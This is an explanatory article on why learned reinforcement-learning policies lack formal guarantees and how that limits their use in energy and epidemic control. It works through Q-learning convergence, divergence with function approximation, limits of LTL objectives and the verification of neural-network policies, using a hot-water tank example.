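# Why reinforcement-learning policies lack guarantees, and how that limits their use in energy management and epidemic control

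## What would count as a guarantee for a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the program's decision rule, called a policy, to increase the total reward. Researchers have trained policies to play computer games, steer robots, run heating plants and choose measures against epidemics. In most of this work, the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numbers that the algorithm adjusts, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

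A learned policy can perform well on average and still act unacceptably in a situation that was rare in training. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour "remains a major barrier to deployment" in safety-critical fields, including driving and energy systems, because networks can fail under rare or changed conditions and testing a policy cannot rule out such failures. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, dates the loss of guarantees to when researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep networks to handle large problems. From then on, "learning guarantees no longer hold". The older alternative builds a policy from an explicit model and a logical specification. The resulting policy is correct by design,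 but the method needs a finite model small enough to search exhaustively.

The survey asserts the barrier more than it measures it. Before anyone can test the claim, "guarantee" needs a definite meaning.

### A hot-water tank as a decision problem

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer tank in a research factory whose middle temperature must stay between 45 and 85 °C during production. The learned controller acts every 180 seconds. The real plant also has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a second store, but a simplified version with one heater and one temperature is enough here.

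The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the temperature $x$), a set of actions (the heater power $u$, from 0 to 1), the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference. Let the toy tank obey

$$x' = x + 3u - d,$$

so that full power adds 3 degrees per step, while hot-water use and heat loss together remove $d$ degrees, somewhere between 0 and 2. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follows.

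Training aims at a high expected return, the average over trajectories of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards matter (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, textbook, 2026). With $\gamma = 0.99$ and three-minute steps, a reward one day away counts for 0.8 percent of the same reward now. Lademann and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the difficulties of controlling a plant that runs continuously.

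The network itself usually alternates two operations: weighted sums, and the function ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a small example from Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, the input (2, 3) gives weighted sums of 20 and −7, the ReLU turns these into 20 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives 40. Two ReLU units are enough to run the tank:

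$$u = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\text{ReLU}(68 - x) - \text{ReLU}(65 - x)\right].$$

The heater runs at full power up to 65 °C. Its power then falls linearly to zero at 68 °C, and it stays off above that. A trained policy has the same form, but with many more units and with weights set by training instead of by hand.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A short proof shows that if this tank starts between 45 and 85 °C, it stays in that range. At 65 or below, the heater adds 3 degrees and the draw removes at most 2, so the next temperature is between 46 and 68. Between 65 and 68, the heater adds exactly $68 - x$, so the next temperature is $68 - d$, which is between 66 and 68. Above 68, the tank cools by at most 2 degrees and cannot warm up. The next temperature is therefore between 45 and 85 in every case, and the same argument applies to each later step.

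The full result is that if $d$ stays between 0 and 2, a tank that starts at any temperature between 45 and 85 °C will, with certainty, stay in that range forever. This claim combines a model of the system, a set of starting states, a specification, a time horizon and a probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses a similar breakdown, in which a verifier provides the guarantee that a safety specification is met with respect to a world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Changing one part of the tank claim at a time shows how much the guarantee depends on those assumptions.

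A guarantee depends on the model of the system as well as on the network. If the start of a production run can remove 4 degrees per step, the tank loses a degree every three minutes even at full power, and it falls from 65 °C to below 45 °C in a little over an hour, although the network has not changed. The model must also cover the computer that runs the network. Proofs normally assume exact arithmetic, but hardware rounds. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier's correct result for the exact network can be false for the deployed one.

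The proof also depends on the tank's starting temperature. The factory has a second mode, which heats only the building and has a lower limit of 40 °C. A tank at 41 °C is within that limit but violates the 45 °C production limit as soon as production mode begins, so the proof does not apply. The original model still supports a weaker guarantee, that the tank will reach 45 °C within twelve minutes, because its temperature rises by at least one degree per step.

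The toy policy provably meets the specification of staying between 45 and 85 °C, but it is also provably inadequate. Once the toy tank has cooled to 68 °C, it never gets warmer than that, while the real plant should supply heat at 70 °C during production. A laxer specification, such as a daily average between 45 and 85 °C, would accept a tank that spends every night at 40 °C.

A guarantee can hold over a short horizon and fail over a longer one. Suppose the draw can reach 3.1 degrees per step, 0.1 degrees more than the heater can supply. A tank that starts at 65 °C or above is still at 49 °C or more after an eight-hour shift, so an eight-hour guarantee holds. Two hours later, the tank can reach the limit and then fall below it. The factory's control problem has no final state, so an eight-hour guarantee does not fully cover it.

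When large draws are possible but rare, the guarantee might be probabilistic, such as that the tank stays in range for a day with probability 0.999. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 31 percent.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A convergence guarantee describes the learning process. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved convergence for Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the return following each pair of state and action, and it corrects an entry after each step. Zhang's theorem establishes that, with finitely many states and actions, the table approaches the optimal values with probability 1 as the number of steps grows without limit. It doesn't bound how far the table is from those values when an engineer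 stops training after a week. The values are also optimal only for the specified reward, which may omit things that matter in practice.

"The decision is correct" concerns one pass through the network. For example, it could mean that the output is full power for every reading between 44 and 50 °C. Checking this requires no model of the tank, although it becomes hard for large networks. Marzari and colleagues call it step-wise verification and consider its tools the most mature. However, a correct decision may not keep the tank warm. When the factory draws 4 degrees per step, full power is the best available action at every temperature below 65 °C, but the tank still goes cold. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already too fast to brake before an obstacle. It has not hit anything yet, but no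 action can save it because the mistake happened several steps earlier.

A claim that the closed loop is safe covers the policy and the system together, where each action affects the next observation. Kresse and colleagues define certified safety using a computed set that contains every state the loop can reach from the starting states within a given number of steps. The loop is certified safe if this set contains no unsafe states. To cover unlimited time, they also require that, from some step on, every state reachable at the next step already lies inside the current set. The interval from 45 to 85 °C has this property. Closed-loop stability means only that the long-run average distance from the desired state stays finite, so a tank that swings between 30 and 95 °C forever is stable in this sense but unsafe.

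"The estimate is accurate" is a statement about sampling. Simulate the tank for $k$ random days and count those on which it leaves its range. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, set out what the count is worth. The observed share lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1 - \delta$, if

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

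Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 simulated days, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million. Researchers call such an estimate "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The 95 percent describes the procedure, so up to one experiment in twenty may give an interval that misses the true probability. The true probability here is the simulator's, which may differ from the real system's. No PAC method exists for estimating the mean of a quantity with no upper limit unless we know more about the structure of the system.

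### Sound and statistical guarantees

A verification method is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Many sound methods are incomplete because they compute with an over-approximation, a set somewhat larger than the set of states the system can reach, and so they can raise false alarms. Kresse and colleagues studied a simulated car controller that did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but their analysis could not certify it and found a possible violation after three steps. They leave open whether sampling missed a rare failure or the over-approximation produced a false alarm. Changing the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space was enough for them to certify it.

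A statistical guarantee has a stated chance of being wrong. Budde and colleagues also call a statistical procedure "sound" if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated. They found that many existing tools do not meet this standard because they rely on textbook approximations.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, rank the deterministic guarantee (no failures) above the probabilistic one (no failures, with a certain probability) and the statistical one (an error rate below $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1 - \delta$). They consider the deterministic kind infeasible in practice because environments are uncertain. The tank proof is deterministic, however, and Kresse and colleagues certified five repaired cruise controllers for unlimited time, so the claim is too strong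 for models. It is hard to dispute for the real world, since nobody can prove that the factory will never draw 4 degrees.

### Why a high average return implies none of this

Expected return sums rewards over time and averages them over trajectories, so a rare disaster can have little effect on it. Suppose the tank's reward deducts one point per euro of gas and 1,000 points for any day on which the temperature leaves its range. A policy that saves two euros a day but violates the range one day in a thousand then scores better than a policy that never violates it. With a penalty of a million points, the same saving would still outweigh one violation in a million days. The deployed controller that Lademann and colleagues analyse had a reward of this type, which combined weighted terms for temperature deviations, fuel costs and switching. Discounting adds to the problem because it gives later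 violations less weight.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that training algorithms meet requirements "only in expectation", and their experiment supports this. They trained more than 250 policies to steer a particle past obstacles and kept the five best, which reached the target in about 95 percent of cases and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verifier still found inputs that would make each of the five hit a wall. When the researchers later tested the same policies with and without a protective component, the collision rates without it were between 0.2 and 0.6 percent.

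Amir and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with 780 policies for a small wheeled robot, each with a success rate of at least 96 percent in training. They checked each policy for three kinds of one-step collision and three kinds of endless turning on the spot, and 778 violated at least one requirement. That number overstates the everyday risk, because a single bad input counts as a violation however rarely the robot would encounter it, but the team also reproduced failures on the physical robot. The two policies that passed all six checks had not stood out from the other 778 by their success rates in training.

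## Why does training not produce a guarantee by itself?

Under certain conditions, Q-learning with a finite table is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values, as Zhang's machine-checked proof confirms. Those conditions show what is missing when a neural network replaces the table.

### Q-learning with a table

For the hot-water tank, round the temperature to whole degrees and allow three heater settings: off, half and full. The range from 45 to 85 °C then has 41 temperatures and 123 pairs of state and action. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the table's entry for action $u$ at temperature $x$, an estimate of the return if every later action is optimal. The correction after each step is

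$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $x'$ is the next temperature and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one. The newer estimate is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the best entry at the next temperature. Suppose the old entry is −10, the reward is −1 and the best next entry is −8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the newer estimate is −8.92, and a step size of 0.1 moves the entry to −9.892.

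The table converges because discounting shrinks errors. If no entry is wrong by more than $e$, the newer estimate is wrong by at most $\gamma e$ on average, so repeated corrections reduce the largest error. Training must keep returning to every pair, since an entry it never visits keeps its initial value. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that an entry can reach its correct value from any starting point, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies out. The sequence $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ meets both requirements, but a constant step size of 0.1 lets the noise persist. Zhang's version uses $1/(t+2)^\nu$ at step $t$, with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1, and collects its data with a fixed policy that can get from any pair to any other.

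On a real plant, the visiting condition requires the controller to switch the heater off at 45 °C repeatedly, which the specification should prevent. Training in a simulator makes these visits harmless, but the theorem then applies to the simulator rather than the plant.

### What changes when a network replaces the table

Tables soon become too large. For example, ten temperatures with 41 levels each give about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ states. The usual solution is a deep Q-network, a neural network that computes the values from the state, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it.

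With continuous temperatures, the same state almost never occurs twice in training, so training cannot visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Practitioners also often keep the step size constant. More fundamentally, corrections are no longer local. Changing a weight to improve the value at 60 °C also changes the values at 50 and 70 °C. A correction can therefore reduce one error and increase another, so the argument that the largest error must shrink fails.

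A classic example needs only two states and one weight $w$. The approximation gives the first state the value $w$ and the second state the value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so both correct values are zero, and $w = 0$ represents them exactly. The first state leads to the second, and training updates only the first. Each update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\left[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\right].$$

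With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times larger. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because the factor exceeds 1 for every positive $\alpha$ if $\gamma$ is above one half. Each increase in the first state's value raises the second state's value by twice as much, which raises the target for the next update.

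The growth requires bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation together, a combination that textbooks call the deadly triad. Bootstrapping uses the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. If training waited for the actual rewards, which are zero, each update would multiply the weight by 0.9. Off-policy data contain states in different proportions from those the policy under evaluation would visit. If the second state led back to the first and training updated both in turn, the second update would multiply the weight by 0.798, and each round trip would shrink it by 12 percent. Function approximation makes both values depend on the same weight. If a table stored them separately, the first value would settle at $\gamma$ times the second.

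Deep Q-networks use all three. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard precaution, a target network. Training computes its targets with a frozen copy of the weights and refreshes the copy periodically. A target network does not help in the two-state example. With the copy frozen at $\hat{w}$, the weight approaches $2\gamma\hat{w}$, so every refresh nearly doubles it, and 14 refreshes multiply it more than 10,000-fold.

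The example rules out a general theorem, but it doesn't show that training usually diverges. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *A Convergent Off-Policy Temporal Difference Algorithm*, note that evaluating a fixed policy with linear features (a weighted sum, as in the example) converges if the data come from that policy. They add a penalty to the updates to restore convergence for other data. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, show that the weights in Q-learning with linear features stay bounded on average if the policy sometimes acts at random and otherwise favours actions with higher estimated values, in a way that becomes no more extreme as the weights grow. This corrects the common belief that linear features make Q-learning liable to diverge. However, the weights reach only a bounded set, whereas Q-learning with a table reaches the optimal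 values, and bounded weights can still encode a bad policy.

Other repairs have similar drawbacks. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) cites counterexamples in which the weights oscillate or grow without limit, and notes that the variants with the broadest convergence proofs settle on biased solutions without good performance guarantees. Analyses of neural networks require stronger assumptions. Of the four analyses of neural Q-learning that Liu and colleagues tabulate, two assume that the data come from a policy that is already near-optimal in some strong sense, although training is meant to find such a policy. Systems whose states can grow without limit are a further source of instability.

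### What policy-gradient methods promise

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust a policy's weights $\theta$ to increase its expected return $J(\theta)$. The algorithm runs the policy, estimates the gradient of $J$ (the direction in which expected return rises fastest), and changes the weights a little in that direction. Actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable.

If $J$ is smooth and bounded, the gradient estimates are right on average and not too noisy, and the step sizes shrink suitably, then the gradient tends to zero. Training therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. This point may be the best policy, but it may also be a local peak or a saddle point, in which case better policies exist.

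A small gradient is weak evidence that a policy is good, even in a problem with no local peaks. Suppose a policy picks a good action worth 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise picks a bad action worth 0. Under the usual softmax formula, which turns adjustable scores into probabilities, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the good action's score is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$ this is 0.000999. An engineer who stops training when the gradient falls below 0.001 could therefore accept a policy that earns a thousandth of the attainable reward.

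Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2020, under stricter conditions. Gradient ascent with a small enough step size converges to the best possible return if the softmax policy has a separate score for every pair of state and action, as in a table, the gradient is exact, and the starting states cover the whole state space. A neural network trained on samples has neither separate scores nor an exact gradient, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

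Proofs in this area are also easy to get wrong. Zhang recounts that one major result in a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on off-policy actor-critic algorithms, which combine a policy gradient with learned values, was entirely wrong according to the paper's own erratum. Zhang expects a machine-checked proof for policy gradients to need major changes to the framework that worked for Q-learning, because each update changes the policy and so changes how the next data are generated.

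### A perfect optimum of the wrong quantity

Even if training found the policy with the highest expected return, that policy might not meet the specification. Safe policy improvement accepts an update only with a proof that the return will not fall, but this proof does not show that the policy meets the specification.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward can correctly encode "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay safe" in every environment. For each such reward, there are transition probabilities under which the return-optimal policy violates the specification more often than necessary. This can happen because discounting makes earlier rewards count for more. Suppose a quick route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. A slow route spends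 one step entering a waiting state, then reaches the goal with probability 0.01 at each later step. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted return is 0.89 for the quick route and 0.49 for the slow one. The return-optimal policy therefore takes the quick route and fails one time in ten, even though the slow route eventually succeeds with probability 1.

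Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 reverses the order, with the slow route now worth 0.91 and the wrong policy 0.90. But if the slow route's chance per step is 0.001 instead of 0.01, its value drops to 0.50 and the wrong policy again has the higher value. An engineer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot tell which $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

Averaging rewards over an infinite run avoids the bias towards speed. If every step after reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a run that reaches it averages 1 however long it takes. More complicated specifications also need memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit has no effect on an infinite average, so if the reward depends only on the current step, this car gets the same average as one that never stops. A reward machine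 solves this problem by using a small automaton to track how many visits have occurred and set the reward accordingly. The paper's main theorem provides such a machine for every specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language that builds requirements from operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". An average reward can therefore express any LTL specification in principle, although an algorithm still has to learn from it.

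Expected return also gives rare disasters little weight, as in the example of the tank's penalty for leaving its range. Learning from samples can make this worse, because the samples may not include a disaster. Suppose one controller costs 100 euros every day, while another costs 90 euros a day but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing 100,000 euros of damage. Both cost 100 euros a day on average. However, a simulation of the second controller over 10,000 days has a 37 percent chance of including no damage, in which case that controller looks 10 percent cheaper.

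### Why finite data cannot settle an infinite horizon

Replacing the reward with the specification itself, and training to maximise the probability that a run satisfies it, cannot in general produce a PAC guarantee, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. This guarantee requires an algorithm that, after a number of samples fixed in advance, returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability, with confidence $1 - \delta$, in any environment of a given size. They show that this is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "In range for the next 100 steps" qualifies, but "always in range" and "eventually in range" do not.

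Two pumps are enough to see why. One never fails, while the other fails permanently with a small probability $p$ each time it runs, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The specification is that no pump ever fails. Always running the sound pump satisfies it with probability 1, and always running the faulty one satisfies it with probability 0, because over unlimited time even a tiny $p$ leads to failure. Until a pump fails, the data give the learner almost no basis for choosing. For a similar pair of environments, Yang and colleagues derive the bound

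$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

on the number of samples $N$. At 95 percent confidence this is about 2,300 samples for $p = 0.001$ and 2.3 million for $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can be smaller still, no number chosen in advance is enough. The result holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at will.

Not knowing $p$ does little harm over a limited time. A day has 480 three-minute steps, so a pump with $p = 10^{-6}$ has a less than 0.05 percent chance of failing within the day, and either choice is nearly optimal. The impossibility arises when a small probability is unknown and the time to act on it is unlimited.

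Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives. In one experiment, they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 percent of the time. The number rose steeply as $p$ fell, and results were similar for the other algorithms and environments. A user who doesn't know $p$ therefore cannot tell when to stop training.

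The theorem is a worst-case result, and PAC algorithms do exist if an engineer knows a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for finite MDPs that does not need this limit. At stage $k$, the algorithm guesses that the smallest nonzero probability is at least $1/2^k$, and it sets both the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure to $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. Because the chances of failure add up to a finite number, only finitely many stages fail, so with probability 1 every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities. If the smallest is one in a million, the guess is not low enough until stage 20, and the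 user cannot tell from the algorithm's output whether it has reached the stage after which every policy is optimal.

Even over a finite horizon, a guarantee can require an impractical number of samples. A heating plant might run for 20 years, or about 3.5 million three-minute steps, so a PAC guarantee is possible in principle. But a pump with a 5 percent chance of failing within those 20 years has $p \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per step. By the same bound, identifying the faulty pump with 95 percent confidence takes at least 157 million samples, or about 900 years of operation. A simulator can produce that many steps quickly, but it includes the faulty pump only if someone has modeled it.

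### Discounted logics

Another way around the result is to change what the formula means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic that gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of classifying it as satisfying or violating the formula. With a discount factor $\lambda$ below 1, "eventually $p$" scores $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true at step $n$. "Always $p$" scores $1 - \lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails. A late failure therefore lowers the score only slightly, and a very unlikely transition has little effect on the expected score.

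This restores PAC learning. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows more generally that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a horizon after which the rest of the run can change the score by at most that tolerance. For $\lambda = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps, or about 23 hours for the tank.

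The new objective is weaker than ordinary LTL. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a tank that stays in range for 23 hours and then goes cold forever still scores 0.99 out of 1. Moving $\lambda$ closer to 1 lengthens the period that matters, but the learner then needs more data. Discounting also lets a policy trade off conflicting requirements. If the plant must always keep the tank warm and must eventually flush the pipes, which cools the tank, no policy can satisfy both requirements under ordinary LTL. The discounted version takes the lower of the two scores, so with $\lambda = 0.99$ the best policy keeps the tank warm for about 69 steps, roughly three and a half hours, and then flushes the pipes.

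Delgrange argues that researchers have largely overlooked learnable logics of this kind, although these logics keep much of LTL's expressive power. Delgrange adds that translating them into reward machines produces extremely large machines, which makes the resulting system harder to verify.

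## Why is a neural network policy hard to check even for one decision?

Training does not guarantee that a policy meets its specification, so an engineer has to check the finished network. The smallest useful check covers a single decision and tests whether the network chooses an acceptable action in every state of some region. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) study policies that control internet traffic, video streaming and computing clusters. They call the opacity of such networks a major obstacle to deployment.

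A neural network policy is opaque in the sense that the engineer has no short description of what it does over a whole region of states, despite knowing every weight and being able to compute the action for any given state almost instantly. A small decision tree would provide such a description, because a person can follow its branches. A network is harder to follow because a single weight usually affects the output in a great many states.

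### Activation patterns

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is one linear formula.

In the hot-water tank's controller, both units are on below 65 °C, only one is on between 65 and 68 °C, and both are off above that. The fourth pattern, with only the other unit on, would need a temperature both below 65 °C and above 68 °C, so it never occurs.

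A network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. With one input and one hidden layer, at most $n + 1$ of these patterns occur, but adding layers can multiply the number of linear pieces in the network's output. For example, the function $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying the function again to its own output doubles the number of rises and falls. Ten such layers contain only 20 units but produce 1,024 linear pieces between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

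### The one-step question

Verification tools check whether any input in a set $X$ makes the network produce an output in a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. If so, the tool returns that input as a counterexample. If not, the network produces no forbidden output anywhere on $X$, even though $X$ usually contains infinitely many inputs.

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the highest-scoring one. $X$ contains every sensor reading that differs from the nominal one by no more than the expected noise, and $Y$ contains every output in which "forward" scores highest.

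This question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of it and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

One half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. An activation pattern can serve as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the network and the sets $X$ and $Y$ become a list of linear inequalities, and linear programming can quickly determine whether they have a common solution. The difficulty comes from the number of patterns to try, so the problem is easy if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

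The other half shows that the problem is as hard as any in NP, by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem has $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange turn it into a network with a single hidden layer. Let each input $x_i$ range from 0 to 1, and let the output be

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}(1 - s_j).$$

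The sum $s_j$ contains $x_i$ for each plain variable in clause $j$ and $1 - x_i$ for each negated one. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value, so the layer has $2n + m$ units. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, so that the inputs form a true-or-false assignment. Each clause that this assignment makes false then subtracts 1 from $y$. The output $y$ can therefore equal $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for checking all one-hidden-layer networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. The problem stays NP-complete even when each weight and bias is restricted to zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

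NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It is a milder difficulty than the undecidability that can arise for closed loops that run forever, because a complete method for an NP-complete problem always finishes eventually.

### From constraint solving to branch and bound

The most direct approach hands the whole question to a general-purpose solver. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe how to encode a ReLU unit with weighted sum $z$ and output $y$, using a switch $b$ that is either 0 or 1 and a spare variable $s$:

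$$z = y - s, \qquad 0 \le y \le M(1 - b), \qquad 0 \le s \le Mb.$$

When $b = 0$, the spare variable is zero and the unit is on. When $b = 1$, the output is zero and the unit is off. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the largest possible value of $|z|$, so in general the encoding requires a bounded set of inputs. The solver then searches over the settings of the $n$ switches. It can often rule out many at once, but in the worst case it has to try all $2^n$.

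Interval propagation is much faster because it does not check individual patterns. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. Take $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the limits gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The true range is 0 to 1, because both units depend on the same $x$ and cannot both output 1. Interval propagation ignores this dependence, so it raises a false alarm if the specification requires an output of at most 1.5.

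Splitting the inputs at 0 removes it. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the units swap roles and the sum is again at most 1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a unit's weighted sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$. Its output lies below the line $h(z - l)/(h - l)$ and above any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $|x|$, the upper lines are $(x + 1)/2$ and $(1 - x)/2$, which sum to 1. The lower lines $\alpha x$ and $-\alpha x$ sum to 0, so relaxation gives the true range without splitting.

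It does less well on the tank's controller. The table below gives the ranges each method computes, with the split at 0 for the absolute value and at 65 °C for the heater.

| Method | Absolute value of x, for x from −1 to 1 | Heater power, from 60 to 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −1.67 to 2.67 |
| Intervals, one split | 0 to 1 | −0.67 to 2.67 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 to 1 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
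| Linear relaxation, one split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Interval arithmetic still gives loose bounds for the heater after the split. Below 65 °C the controller subtracts two quantities that rise and fall together, but the method bounds each one separately, as if they were independent.

Branch and bound automates the splitting. The tool first computes limits for all of $X$. If these are too loose to show whether the property holds, it divides the problem in two and computes limits for each part. It then discards the parts where the property provably holds and repeats the process on the rest. It can divide the range of an input, as above, or treat the cases where a chosen unit is on and off separately. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for an image with 3,072 pixel values would give $2^{3072}$, so tools for image networks mostly divide on units. In the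 worst case, the number of parts still grows exponentially.

### What current tools can do

The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Researchers check ten properties across these networks, which gives 186 questions. When Katz and colleagues first tried to answer them, the answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

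The competition's main track tested 13 tools on 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to tighten its limits. It answered 94 percent of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 92 percent. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies relaxation without branching answered 46 percent. The participants voted on which sets of questions to include, so these percentages are not success rates for networks in general.

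The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition's winner answered all 18 questions about an image network with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But it answered only 38 of 60 questions about far smaller image networks, a set the organisers had chosen to include hard cases. Difficulty depends on how many units are undecided, meaning on for some inputs in $X$ and off for others. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout $X$ is linear there. One set of questions in the competition uses networks that have been rewritten into equivalent ones with more undecided units, which makes them harder to verify.

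Verification is now often practical for a small feedforward policy and a clearly stated one-step property. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that many policies for computer systems use small networks because they take only a few inputs, which experts have designed by hand. The competition also included networks that predict operating settings for power grids. These are not reinforcement-learning policies, but they have up to 402 inputs, and the winner settled 68 of 69 questions about whether the predictions could break physical or operating limits by more than a set tolerance.

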